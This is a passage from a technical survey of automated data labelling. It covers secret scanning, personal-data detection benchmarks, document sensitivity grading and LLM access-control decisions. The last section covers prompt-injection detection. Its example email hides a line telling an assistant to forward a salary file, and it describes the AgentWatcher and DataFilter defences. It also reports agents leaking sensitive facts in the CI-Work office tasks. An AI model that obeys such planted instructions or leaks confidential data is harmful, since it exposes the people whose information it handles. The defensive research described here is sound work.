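More recent results also focus on false alarms. GitHub reports that a new verification step removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers had confirmed as false. A step that rejected every alert would have scored 100% on that set, so the figure doesn't measure how many real secrets GitHub's step discards. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* reports a 95% reduction on a different dataset, with recall kept within a preset limit that GitHub does not publish. It also reports that the model sometimes gave a plausible explanation about the wrong string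 because a nearby variable had a more suspicious name, a failure that clean benchmarks don't reveal. GitHub has since built its own context-aware classifier, which cut the median scan time by 86%.

Microsoft has applied the same approach beyond code. Chen (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Secret Finder*, describes a system that detects credentials in emails, chats, documents and screenshots in one stage and verifies them in another. It is meant for text like Omar's message about the payroll login.

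GitHub reserved automatic blocking for pattern matching, the more certain of its two methods, much as Microsoft advises for background labelling. GitHub's push protection stops developers from uploading code that contains a secret, but it is on by default only for token types whose patterns are reliable enough to avoid excessive false alarms (*GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March*). When GitHub released AI password detection as a public beta in July 2024, it announced that the findings would appear in a separate tab and would not block uploads (*Secret scanning detects generic passwords with AI (public beta)*, 2024).

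## Finding personal data: rules, small classifiers and language models

As with secrets, some personal data has a recognisable format, such as phone numbers and card numbers, but a person's religion or illness can come up in almost any words. A labeler for personal data must find the relevant stretch of text (the span), name the type of data, and grade how sensitive it is.

Suppose one of Nora's files contains the note "Omar is allergic to penicillin. His mobile is 020 7946 0018." A good detector would mark a name, an allergy and a phone number, and grade the allergy highest. A policy gate could then apply the highest grade to the whole file.

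To classify a file, a detector doesn't have to find every sensitive span. If one correctly graded span is enough to make a file confidential, the detector is unlikely to miss a file with ten health details altogether. In redaction, which means removing the sensitive parts, each miss matters more because the missed span stays in the text. Researchers designed most of the tests below for redaction, so the tests count each span separately.

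### Tagging words or writing a list

A token classifier tags every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. One example is Privacy Filter, a free model that OpenAI (2026) released in April. It has eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. Each category has four tags, which mark the beginning, inside or end of a span, or a span of one token. Another tag marks ordinary text, for a total of 8 × 4 + 1 = 33. The model scores all 33 tags for every token in a single pass. A second step then picks the best valid sequence of tags, so that an "end" never appears without a "beginning".

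Privacy Filter could tag Omar's name and phone number, but it has no category for allergies. To add one, Nora's company would have to train the model further on labelled examples. But the model is small enough to run on a laptop, so the company doesn't have to send unlabelled files off-site.

A general-purpose language model lists the personal data it finds, usually in JSON, a structured text format. Nora could add allergies to the search by editing the prompt. But software then has to read the list and search the original text for each item, which fails if the model breaks the format or miscopies a phrase. Writing a list one token at a time is also slower than tagging everything at once.

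### Five detectors on 1,000 records

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared small classifiers and language models with Presidio, the rule-based tool that also recognises names. Its benchmark has 13,427 records in 25 languages, in formats such as emails, chat transcripts and log entries, and covers 51 types of personal data. Five detectors were run on 1,000 of the records, 40 per language. One was GLiNER, a small model that takes the category names as part of its input.

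| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact boundaries | Recall on the most sensitive tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

For the main score, a prediction must have the right type and overlap at least part of the true span. The two language models ranked highest and Presidio lowest in every language, including English.

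The most sensitive tier contains religion, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, crime, health, ethnicity and date of birth. Most of these have no fixed format that a pattern could match. Presidio did better on the least sensitive tier, which includes cities and job titles, but found only 23% of the items there. The other four detectors had their highest recall on the most sensitive tier. Privacy Filter's recall of 0.57 somewhat overstates its performance, because much of it came from broad labels for IDs and accounts, and it still had difficulty with religion. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed almost a quarter of the most sensitive items.

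A company should check these tiers before copying them. Vats and colleagues based the top tier largely on the special categories in European data protection law, and put passwords and card numbers in the middle tier. Under that scheme, the payroll password would count as less sensitive than Omar's birthday.

The researchers also recorded whether each item appeared in complete, partial or masked form. Presidio found 23% of complete mentions, such as "John Smith", but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a social security number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of partial mentions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Masked mentions, such as "[NAME]", were harder for both language models, and Presidio found 7% of them. Missing "[NAME]" usually does little harm, because it reveals only that a name used to be there. But the masked group also includes text with scanning errors,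 such as a 0 in place of an O, which a person can often still read.

A language model wrote all the records, so none of the personal data is real. Vats and colleagues warn that generated text may mention religion or health in unusually distinctive words, which would make those types of data easier for language models to find. They have not yet measured whether the detectors rank in the same order on real documents. Claude Opus 4.6 also helped compile the benchmark's patterns, which might slightly favour Claude Sonnet 4.6.

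### Why 90.5% agreement can give a kappa of 0.25

Two people checked 510 of the benchmark's annotations and accepted about 99% of the types and spans. They agreed with each other on the sensitivity tier 90.5% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.25.

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each person kept their own mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

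The published figures imply that chance agreement, p_e, was about 0.873, since (0.905 − 0.873) / (1 − 0.873) ≈ 0.25. Chance agreement that high suggests the two people were judging whether each existing tier was right and nearly always said yes. If each accepted 93.2% of the tiers at random, both would accept 86.9% and both would reject 0.5%, for a total of about 87.3%. With that acceptance rate and the observed agreement of 90.5%, both people rejected about 10 of the 510 tiers, and only one rejected another 48 or so.

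The human reviewers accepted most tiers but rarely objected to the same ones. Kappa is often low when one answer dominates (the prevalence paradox). The 0.25 means that borderline tiers are uncertain, not that most tiers are wrong. Three language models that graded the records also scored the tiers lowest, between 5.8 and 6.9 out of 10. Errors on this scale could shift the recall for each tier, but they could hardly explain a gap between 0.07 and 0.77.

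### Messy text and a small language model

Rules did much better in *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, September 2026), which tested Presidio and a language model on 100 tidy English examples and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or a second language mixed in. The language model was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with about 3 billion parameters, used without training or examples for the task. Its results are therefore weak evidence about much larger models such as GPT-4.1.

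| Type | Presidio's recall, tidy → messy | Qwen2.5-3B's recall, tidy → messy |
|---|---|---|
| US social security numbers | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.92 |
| IP addresses | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.86 |
| Card numbers | 0.90 → 0.70 | 1.00 → 0.54 |
| Phone numbers | 0.80 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| People's names | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.78 |
| Places | 0.73 → 0.46 | 0.94 → 0.47 |

A pattern for social security numbers works regardless of the surrounding text. Card numbers were harder for Presidio because the messy examples had odd spacing or no separators. It found every date of birth, but its precision on the messy text was only 0.49 because it marked plain numbers such as "6574" as dates.

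Many of Qwen's misses were naming errors. It often found a card number but called it a social security number, or included a city in a longer address instead of listing it separately. If a gate treats both kinds of number as confidential, the first mistake doesn't change the file's label.

Qwen's failures to return a usable list matter more. On 14 of the messy examples (2.5%), software couldn't read its output. A gate can treat those files as sensitive as a precaution. But Qwen returned a valid, empty list for a message that began "lmao yeah so Daniel Singh was like just email me at", followed by an email address. A gate can't distinguish that list from a correct answer about harmless text.

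The low scores on places may be partly due to the test data. The software that filled in the examples invented cities such as "Salaston", which no model could have seen in training. Real cities may be easier to detect.

### When the categories don't match

The same tool can score very differently when a benchmark uses different categories. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets and reduced their more than 80 names for types of data to 48. It tested eight systems, none of them a general-purpose language model, on 1,398 records, and every F1 score was below 0.14. Presidio had the best overall score, but it scored 0.02 on social security numbers and zero on card numbers and IP addresses.

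A prediction counted only if both its boundaries and its type matched exactly, and several of the types cause problems:

- The "person" type also covers gender, age, height and eye colour, so a detector can find every name and still miss many "persons".
- A separate "name" type exists alongside "person", so a detector can find a name and still give it the wrong type.
- About a quarter of the test items are financial reporting terms, such as revenue. These aren't personal data, and most privacy tools don't look for them.

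Jha's results also list IP addresses as a type that Presidio doesn't cover, although Zafar and Nowaczyk measured perfect recall on them. Jha attributes the low scores to training systems for one narrow domain. This explanation fits some of the results, such as a financial model's 70% precision and 2% recall, but mismatched categories probably explain many of the zero scores.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) describes a more careful comparison, limited to categories that clearly cover the same thing. For example, it leaves out a general "account number" label because that could include non-bank accounts. It also compares recall at a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1% on chatbot conversations, because detectors that do well on benchmarks can still flag too much ordinary text.

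### OpenAI's scores for Privacy Filter

OpenAI reports in its documentation that Privacy Filter scored an F1 of 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark. OpenAI mapped the benchmark's labels to the filter's eight categories and dropped any that didn't match one. The test therefore avoids most of PIIBench's problems, but it also excludes anything the filter wasn't built to find.

OpenAI then raised the score to 0.974 by correcting the benchmark. GPT-5.4 reviewed spans that the filter had marked and the benchmark hadn't, and human reviewers agreed with it on all 100 cases they checked. For spans that the filter had missed, GPT-5.4 and the reviewers agreed only 85% of the time, so OpenAI left those labels unchanged, which meant the corrections could reduce the number of false alarms counted against the filter but not the number of misses.

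Scores elsewhere are lower. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) ran the filter on 100 synthetic payslips, invoices and similar documents and measured an F1 of 0.587. After masking, about 25% of the true values remained in the text word for word. That figure excludes partly masked values, so the real exposure may be higher. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation on 32 benchmarks, reports that the filter beat Presidio on every dataset with personal-data labels, but GPT-4o beat the filter on three of six English ones.

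The filter relies heavily on nearby words. OpenAI tested it on phone numbers with and without a clue such as "my home landline number". Recall was 92% when the clue came before the number, 57% when it came after, and 32% when there was no clue. The filter could therefore do poorly on a spreadsheet of numbers with no surrounding text. Recall also fell in conversations where an account number got a code name, such as "marigold", long before the number itself appeared.

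The filter seems to raise two false alarms even in the sample email from OpenAI's own announcement. It masks the date of a product launch as a private date and a project file number as an account number, but OpenAI's definitions cover dates that identify a private person and identifiers for accounts.

Training on local data can help a lot. The filter's F1 was 0.545 on a set of legal and medical questions in which only the writer's own details count as personal data. Training on 1% of the set's training examples raised it to 0.879, and training on 10% raised it to 0.962. OpenAI still recommends human review for sensitive work and lists human resources, Nora's department, among the areas that need extra caution.

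### Sensitive facts that no single span carries

A phone number is harmless in a public directory but may not be in a medical record. Privacy researchers call this idea contextual integrity, and Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 200 documents around it in *REDACTIONBENCH*. They marked some items as always sensitive and others as sensitive only in certain contexts, and asked 85 people to redact excerpts.

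The participants hid 89.4% of the always-sensitive items but only 47.7% of the contextual ones. Some participants hid nearly every contextual item and others hid hardly any. Such items have no single right label, so an organisation has to decide which ones to treat as sensitive and write that down.

The researchers scored models on how well they hid the always-sensitive items, with penalties for hiding harmless text or marking boundaries badly. On 48 documents, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Privacy Filter scored 0.64. A majority vote of the participants scored 0.77. Because the score normally gives no credit for contextual items, hidden or not, the best models' lead over people doesn't show that the models judge context better. Results also varied by format. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.77 on emails but only 0.44 on logs, which software agents often have to read.

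In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested whether readers could still infer sensitive facts after redaction. They listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from 514 texts, mostly real emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. They also wrote 187 policies, such as one that keeps strategic business plans confidential. Models redacted the texts to comply with the policies, and GPT-4.1-mini judged which facts a reader could still infer.

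Masking words and phrases removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model. GPT-5 removed 39% by masking and 72% by rewriting the text. But rewriting also removed more of the harmless facts, leaving 49% of them, compared with 80% after masking.

Omar's email about closing the Leeds office has the same problem. A detector could mark "Leeds" as a place and "March" as a date, but masking both would still leave a message about closing an office. Labeling is easier than redacting, because a labeler can restrict the whole email. But it still has to recognise that the plan is confidential, which it can't do from a list of names, places and dates.

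A model can also miss more sensitive facts when text arrives in pieces. Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano redact each piece of a text before seeing the next. It removed 55% of the sensitive facts, compared with 64% when it saw the whole text. An agent that labels each tool result as it arrives faces a similar difficulty, because a later email may reveal why an earlier one was sensitive.

### Which method suits which data

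| Data | Best-supported method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers, IP addresses | rules | formats the rule doesn't expect |
| Card numbers | rules with a checksum | odd spacing |
| Names in ordinary English text | a small name-finding model | unusual names and initials |
| Phone numbers in varied formats | a language model | slower than rules |
| Health, religion, politics | a large language model | missed about a quarter in REDACT |
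| Initials and partial numbers | a large language model | missed 16% to 22% in REDACT |
| Confidential plans and other contextual facts | a large language model with a written policy | people disagree about the right answer |

How well a language model finds personal data depends heavily on its size. On all 200 documents of Brynjólfsson and colleagues' benchmark, the best of the smaller models that write out lists scored 0.45, compared with 0.58 for Privacy Filter and 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.6. A company that can't send its files to a large model may therefore do better with a classifier and rules than with a small language model.

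Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running rules, a classifier and a language model side by side and merging their findings, but they did not test this combination. The combined system would miss only what all three miss, but it would also repeat every false alarm from each of them unless the merging step filters the results. Without filtering, Presidio's tendency to mark plain numbers as dates could make many of the company's spreadsheets look sensitive. One remedy is to accept each detector's findings only for the types of data it detects well.

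The newest general-purpose models in these tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from the first half of 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably miss fewer health details and abbreviated names. They are less likely to resolve the contextual cases, where people split almost evenly.

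## Grading whole documents and deciding who may read them

To label a whole document, a labeler has to work out what it contains and who should receive it. The contents are usually clear from the text. Anyone who opens Nora's salary file can see that it lists names and yearly pay. But nothing in the file shows that Omar may read it and the head of engineering may not. Someone at the company decided that, perhaps without writing it down.

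### Contextual integrity

The main theory of who ought to receive information is contextual integrity. Helen Nissenbaum formulated it in 2004, and Barth and colleagues gave it a formal structure two years later, as *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) recounts. The theory judges a flow of information, which it describes by five parameters. Suppose Omar's doctor sends Nora a note about his illness:

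- **Subject:** Omar, whom the information is about.
- **Sender:** his doctor.
- **Recipient:** Nora.
- **Information type:** a diagnosis.
- **Terms of transmission:** in confidence, to arrange sick leave.

A flow is appropriate if all five fit the norms of the setting. If Nora forwards the note to Lena, the recipient changes and the flow becomes inappropriate, although the text is the same. It also becomes inappropriate if Nora keeps the note but uses it to decide whom to make redundant, because that breaks the terms. A person's role matters too. If Omar's doctor also sat on the company's board, she could read his medical record as his doctor but not as a board member.

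*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that software based on this theory often reduces it to protecting a fixed set of sensitive information or enforcing policy rules. A sensitivity tier reduces it in this way, because it records little beyond the type of information. An access-control list adds the recipient, but neither label records the purpose, so a gate that checks only these two can't stop Nora from using the note to plan redundancies.

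Contextual integrity doesn't supply the norms either. In Barth and colleagues' formal version, somebody has to write them down first.

### Grading what a document contains

Language models are clearly better than rules at grading content. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) tested both on 1,000 synthetic documents in seven categories, including medical, financial, confidential and safe. A set of 48 regexes put 52.7% of the documents in the right category, but none of the medical or confidential ones. Four commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scored between 75% and 80%. Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, scored 86.3% with the same prompt and 95.0% after fine-tuning on about 78,000 examples.

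The commercial models made more errors on safe documents than on any other category. They flagged between 22% and 63% of the safe documents, compared with 2% for the fine-tuned model. Some of this gap probably exists because the fine-tuned model learned the benchmark's definition of "safe" from training data that included thousands of borderline examples. On 500 documents from public datasets, the fine-tuned model's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 shrank to about 7 points.

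The fine-tuned model recognised only 68 of the 100 medical documents, but it classified the other 32 as personal data or confidential, so a gate that protects all three categories equally would still treat them correctly. A more serious limitation is that every system read only the first 6,000 characters, so it would have missed a salary table on page five of a report.

The answer key also contained mistakes. Two people relabelled 200 of the documents without seeing the key. The fine-tuned model's labels had differed from the key on 25 of them, and both reviewers judged the key wrong in 15 of those cases.

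Models are worse at recognising sensitivity that depends on a legal concept. US agencies may withhold records of the internal deliberations that precede a decision. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested whether models could find such material in 4,502 sentences from the Clinton White House, 29% of which were deliberative. One example is a suggestion that the president "could also announce" an expansion of a volunteer programme.

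| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | bare question | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | legal definition and reasoning steps | 54.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | the same, plus five difficult examples | 54.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | bare question, up to three votes | 76.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | bare question | 55.4% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | legal definition and reasoning steps | 50.7% | 77.8% |

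Even the prompts with the best recall missed about one in five deliberative sentences, and nearly half of the sentences they flagged were not deliberative. The annotators and the models both judged each sentence without the surrounding text. Larooij and Graus leave open whether more context would help.

The sentences that every version of the Qwen prompt correctly marked as deliberative had a recognisable style. About 85% contained a first-person word such as "we", and 75% contained a verb such as "could" or "should". Among the sentences that every version correctly passed as harmless, the figures were 35% and 17%. Omar's email about the Leeds office lacks this style, and it announces a decision the company has already made, so it wouldn't count as deliberative however sensitive it is. A labeler needs the right definition of "sensitive" for the organisation to grade content well.

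### Markings that give the answer away

A test can greatly overstate a labeler's performance if the documents contain their own labels. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, found this problem in US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. The cables are valuable for testing because trained officials classified each one when they wrote it. The researchers selected 16,000 cables and counted the 52.4% that carried a formal access restriction as sensitive.

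The text of the cables contained three kinds of leftover marking:

- codes at the start of paragraphs, such as "(S)" for secret
- sentences stating that the cable "is classified SECRET"
- repeated distribution notices, such as "Not for Internet Distribution"

A simple classifier based on word frequencies was 99.0% accurate on the raw cables and 86.3% accurate after the researchers removed the markings. The second figure comes from the cleaned sample of 16,000, so a different mix of cables might explain part of the drop.

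The 99% score gives little indication of how the classifier would do on unmarked files, which are the ones that most need a labeler. A labeler should still use a marking when there is one.

Length may be another shortcut. The median sensitive cable had 276 words, and the median non-sensitive one had 64. Zainab and colleagues report that a classifier using only length did much worse than the others, but they don't give its score.

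BERT, a small language model trained on the cables, was the best of the six classifiers. Its accuracy was 89.1%, and it missed 13% of the sensitive cables. Its input was limited to the first 256 tokens of each cable, which left out the end of most sensitive cables.

*A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, describes a system that reads both the beginning and the end of each document. Its core "agents" are small trained networks that exchange lists of numbers, without prompts or written reasoning. The core system caught 92.0% of the sensitive cables, compared with 86.7% for BERT. A much simpler change, penalising misses more heavily during training, had already raised BERT's recall to 90.3%, with some loss of precision.

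A prompted language model is used only in the last step, where it settles disagreements between the core system and a second classifier that scores the vocabulary of the whole cable. Only 289 long cables reached this step, and the reported recall rose by 1.5 percentage points to 93.5%. But by the paper's own count, the step changed only 96 predictions, 90 of them for the better. Even if all 90 were sensitive cables that had been missed, recall across the 8,387 sensitive cables would rise by at most 1.1 percentage points.

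Many of the core system's 1,484 errors had confidence scores between 0.9 and 0.98, as did many of its correct answers. A company that had people review only low-confidence documents would therefore miss many of the mistakes.

### When a model also chooses the readers

*Privacy Conductor*, a study from October 2026, tests both parts of the labeler's job on the same documents. It uses 105 synthetic documents from a fictional clinic, covering 21 types such as lab reports, billing statements and employment contracts. Twenty-four people each request every document, which makes 2,520 decisions. Ten of the people are patients, and the rest are doctors, nurses, billing specialists, HR managers and IT contractors.

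Each document has a sensitivity tier and an access-control list of permitted roles. A fixed gate makes these checks in order and refuses the request at the first failure:

1. The requester must hold a role that counts in the current context. A doctor acting as an administrator fails here.
2. The role must be on the document's access-control list.
3. For most tiers, the requester must also be assigned to the person the document is about. A doctor can't open the chart of another doctor's patient.

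With labels written by a human annotator, the gate permitted 259 requests and refused 2,261, as intended. The researchers then had language models write the labels and changed nothing else, so any change in a decision came from the labels. They used six models, one in two configurations. In the table, a release or refusal is wrongful if it contradicts the annotator's labels, and the last column shows how many decisions varied when the same model labelled the documents five times.

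| Labeler | Tier matched | Access-control list matched | Wrongful releases | Wrongful refusals | Decisions that varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking off | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
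| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

With GPT-5.4-mini, 11 of 244 releases (4.5%) were wrongful, and with Sonnet 5, 64 of 289 (22%) were. These rates are more informative than wrongful releases as a share of all 2,520 decisions, because most of the requests were easy to refuse. In 1,620 of them, the requester came from the wrong context altogether, such as an IT contractor asking for a medical record. The labels also blocked between 10% and 39% of the legitimate requests.

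The gate's third check kept many of the labelling errors from causing leaks. If a model wrongly adds billing specialists to the list for a lab report, the report leaks only if a billing specialist is assigned to that patient. GPT-5.4 added more roles than it left out, yet it caused only nine wrongful releases. An organisation that relies on role lists alone would probably leak more with the same labels.

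The Claude models wrongly added 2 to 4.5 times as many roles as they wrongly left out, while GPT-5.4-mini left out more than it added. A company that switches labeling models could therefore loosen or tighten its access policy without meaning to.

The researchers also restored the annotator's labels one field at a time to find the cause of each wrongful release. In every case, the cause was an error in the access-control list. Errors in the tier caused no wrongful releases, probably because the tiers that the models confused require the same checks.

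But the tier scores are less impressive than they seem. The prompt included each document's type, and 19 of the 21 types each appear in only one tier. A lookup table that gave each type its most common tier would classify 100 of the 105 documents correctly (95%), more than any of the models did. Most of the models' errors were on records that contained both clinical and financial material. The models had to choose one tier for these records, but the prompt didn't specify which took priority, so even the tier depended partly on a local convention.

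### The same document, a different label

The variation between runs is strong evidence because the researchers compared each model only with itself, on identical input, so the result doesn't depend on the annotator being right. Tiers were fairly stable, with each configuration assigning the same tier in all five runs for at least 87% of the documents. The share of documents given the same access-control list in all five runs ranged from 91% for GPT-5.4-nano to 26% for Haiku 4.5.

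The labels from Opus 4.8 caused between 34 and 57 wrongful releases, depending on the run. If a company labels its files once, its policy depends on which run it keeps. If it relabels a file at every request, a nurse might be able to open the file on Monday but not on Tuesday.

The comparison between companies isn't quite fair. The Claude models ran at their default settings, which may add randomness, while the OpenAI models ran at a temperature of 0 where possible, which removes most of it. Even so, each OpenAI model changed between 13 and 40 decisions.

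A labeler that rarely changes its decisions can still be unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano changed the fewest decisions, 13, but nine of those were on requests that the gate should refuse. GPT-5.4 changed 40, all on requests that the gate should permit.

Labeling each document five times and keeping the majority answer did not reliably reduce wrongful releases. With Opus 4.8, voting produced 33, one fewer than its best single run. With Sonnet 5, it produced 66, more than any of the five individual runs. Voting can increase mistakes when a model gives the same wrong answer in most runs. Suppose a model wrongly adds nurses to ten lists, making each mistake in three of five runs. An average run then contains six of these mistakes, but the majority vote contains all ten.

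Voting also failed for the small Qwen model in Larooij and Graus' study, where recall fell from 45.8% to 40.0%. The votes weren't independent, because the second and third calls had access to the earlier answers. In a related setup, a second call critiqued the first one's reasoning and often removed correct flags along with the false alarms.

### Judging a disclosure directly

A clinic chooses its own access-control lists, but an outside authority decides whether some disclosures are allowed. *Privacy Conductor* also tested the models on 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA, the US health privacy law, taken from the benchmark *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025). The models read a summary of each case, along with its sender, recipient and other details, and answered whether HIPAA permitted the disclosure, prohibited it or didn't apply. This test didn't use labels or a gate.

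The most accurate configuration, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the court-based answers on 87.8% of the cases. But only 20 of the disclosures were prohibited, and it classified 11 of those as permitted. With so few cases, the true error rate on prohibited disclosures could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Disclosures that end up in court are also probably harder to judge than a clinic's everyday requests. Still, an unwritten local policy can't explain these mistakes, because HIPAA is a public law. The models did have to recall the law from memory, since the prompt didn't include the relevant articles.

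An agent can also judge a disclosure just before sending it, when it knows both the recipient and the purpose. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, the agent found about four facts the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't get.

The agents leaked at least one sensitive fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of the tasks, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it passed on only 53% of the facts that recipients needed. GPT-5 passed on 93% and leaked in 27.8% of the tasks. On average, agents leaked more when writing to a user's superiors than to subordinates. These results measure what agents do, so they may understate how well the same models would label each fact if asked. The models are also fairly old.

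### Would supplying the policy help?

*Privacy Conductor* concludes that language models can describe what a document contains but can't decide who should receive it. The wrongful releases and refusals are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because one annotator chose the "correct" access-control lists and the text doesn't fully determine them. A model that chose a different list may have made an error, or it may have lacked a rule that only the annotator knew. The study acknowledges that, with only one annotator, it can't separate model error from ordinary human disagreement.

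The prompt included part of the policy. The models were to send clinical records to clinical staff, financial records to billing and employment records to HR, restrict mental-health records to doctors, and give access to as few roles as necessary. But the prompt didn't specify who could read a staff schedule, or whether a record with both a diagnosis and a billing code should go to clinical staff, billing staff or both, so the models had to guess, as a new employee with the same instructions would have.

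The results suggest how much the models were guessing. GPT-5.4 matched the annotator's list on only 23% of the documents but gave the same list in all five runs on 76%, so it consistently disagreed with the annotator on at least half of them. That looks like a different reading of the policy, which a sentence or two in the prompt might correct. Haiku 4.5 repeated its own list on only 26% of the documents, which looks more like guessing. GPT-5.4-mini matched 80% of the lists with the same prompt, so the instructions were enough for at least one model to get most of them right, although its habits may simply have resembled the annotator's.

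The direct test would be to add the clinic's full rules to the prompt and run the experiment again, with a second person labelling the documents from the same instructions. Neither has happened yet, but studies of related tasks suggest that supplying a policy helps unevenly:

- **A legal definition.** In Larooij and Graus' study, adding the definition and reasoning steps raised the small model's recall from 46% to 75%, though its precision fell. Gemini did slightly worse with them, perhaps because it already had a good grasp of the law.
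- **The text of a law.** In *PrivaCI-Bench*, retrieving the relevant rules generally gave the best results on HIPAA but reduced accuracy on European data protection law and the EU AI Act.
- **A person's stated preferences.** Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, asked 307 people to describe their privacy preferences and then decide which phone apps could use their camera, contacts or location. With these descriptions, GPT-4o's agreement with each person's decisions rose only from 66.5% to 70.4%, and for some people it fell.
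- **Exact permissions.** Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, gave models a list of the database tables and columns that each user could read. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini refused 71% of the forbidden requests when it decided and answered in one step. When a separate call checked the finished database query against the permissions, it refused 86%. Longer and more complex policies made every system less reliable.

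A model can also give the right answer without using the policy. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested five models on compliance questions and found that many correct verdicts stayed the same when the researchers deleted the rule, swapped it for another or reversed its meaning. The models responded much more to the rule when the outcome depended on it. A company that tests its labeler only on easy documents could therefore think the model is following its policy when it is relying on general habits.

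Groschupp and colleagues' study also gives a reason not to treat one person's decision as the truth. When participants saw the model's reasons for a different decision, they agreed with the model 49% of the time. Some of the annotator's lists at the fictional clinic might also have changed if they had been reviewed.

If a policy is precise enough to write down in full, a model may not need to apply it. Klisura and colleagues produced their answer key with an ordinary program that compared each request with the permissions. Similarly, if the clinic's policy lets doctors and nurses read lab reports, the model only has to recognise a lab report, and a program can look up who may read it in a table.

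No such table would cover Omar's email about the Leeds office. Only people who already know about the closure should read it, and that group may change from week to week. A model could tell from the text that the plan is confidential, but it would have to ask Omar who is allowed to know.

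## Labelling untrusted instructions

To choose an integrity label, a labeler can ask whether a text contains a malicious instruction, or whether an outsider could have written it. People often confuse these questions, but one calls for a judgement about content and the other for a fact about origin. In Nora's mailbox, the answers often differ:

| Email | Malicious instruction? | Could an outsider have written it? |
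|---|---|---|
| Lena asks what the company pays its engineers | no | yes |
| Lena's email has a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the salary file | yes | yes |
| Omar asks Nora to change the payroll password | no | no |
| Omar forwards a fake invoice from a stranger | no | yes, the invoice |

A gate like the one in FIDES needs to know the origin. Most prompt-injection detectors judge the content.

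### How detectors and filters work

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, describe a detector that checks the text behind an action the agent is about to take:

1. A small model processes the user's task, everything the agent has read and the proposed action. Software measures how strongly the action draws on each earlier token, using the model's internal attention weights. It picks the three short stretches with the highest weights and keeps 150 tokens before each and 50 after.
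2. Another small model reads these extracts along with the task, the action and a list of written rules. One rule, for example, counts any request for something beyond the user's task as an injection. The model gives a brief reason, answers yes or no, and copies out the suspected injection.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of two types of attack from 22% to 1% or less. When there was no attack, it lowered task completion from 73% to 71%. The 1% is a share of all injections, including the 78% that failed even with no detector, so it understates the miss rate. Of the injections that would have worked, AgentWatcher let through roughly one in twenty for one attack type and almost none for the other.

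The rules seem to matter more than the tracing. The second model did about as well on AgentDojo when it read the full text instead of the extracts. On other data, tracing made the largest difference for code, where it reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 10% to 3%. Each check takes about eight seconds, so the researchers suggest running AgentWatcher only before risky actions.

A filter deletes suspicious text and passes on the rest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, built one from Llama 3.1 8B. They started with 19,000 harmless examples, each containing an instruction and some data. They inserted an instruction from one example into the data of another, then trained the model to reproduce the data without it. They also included unaltered examples so the model would learn to copy harmless text in full. DataFilter reduced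 attack success from over 40% to about 2%, averaged over several benchmarks, and task performance fell by about 1%.

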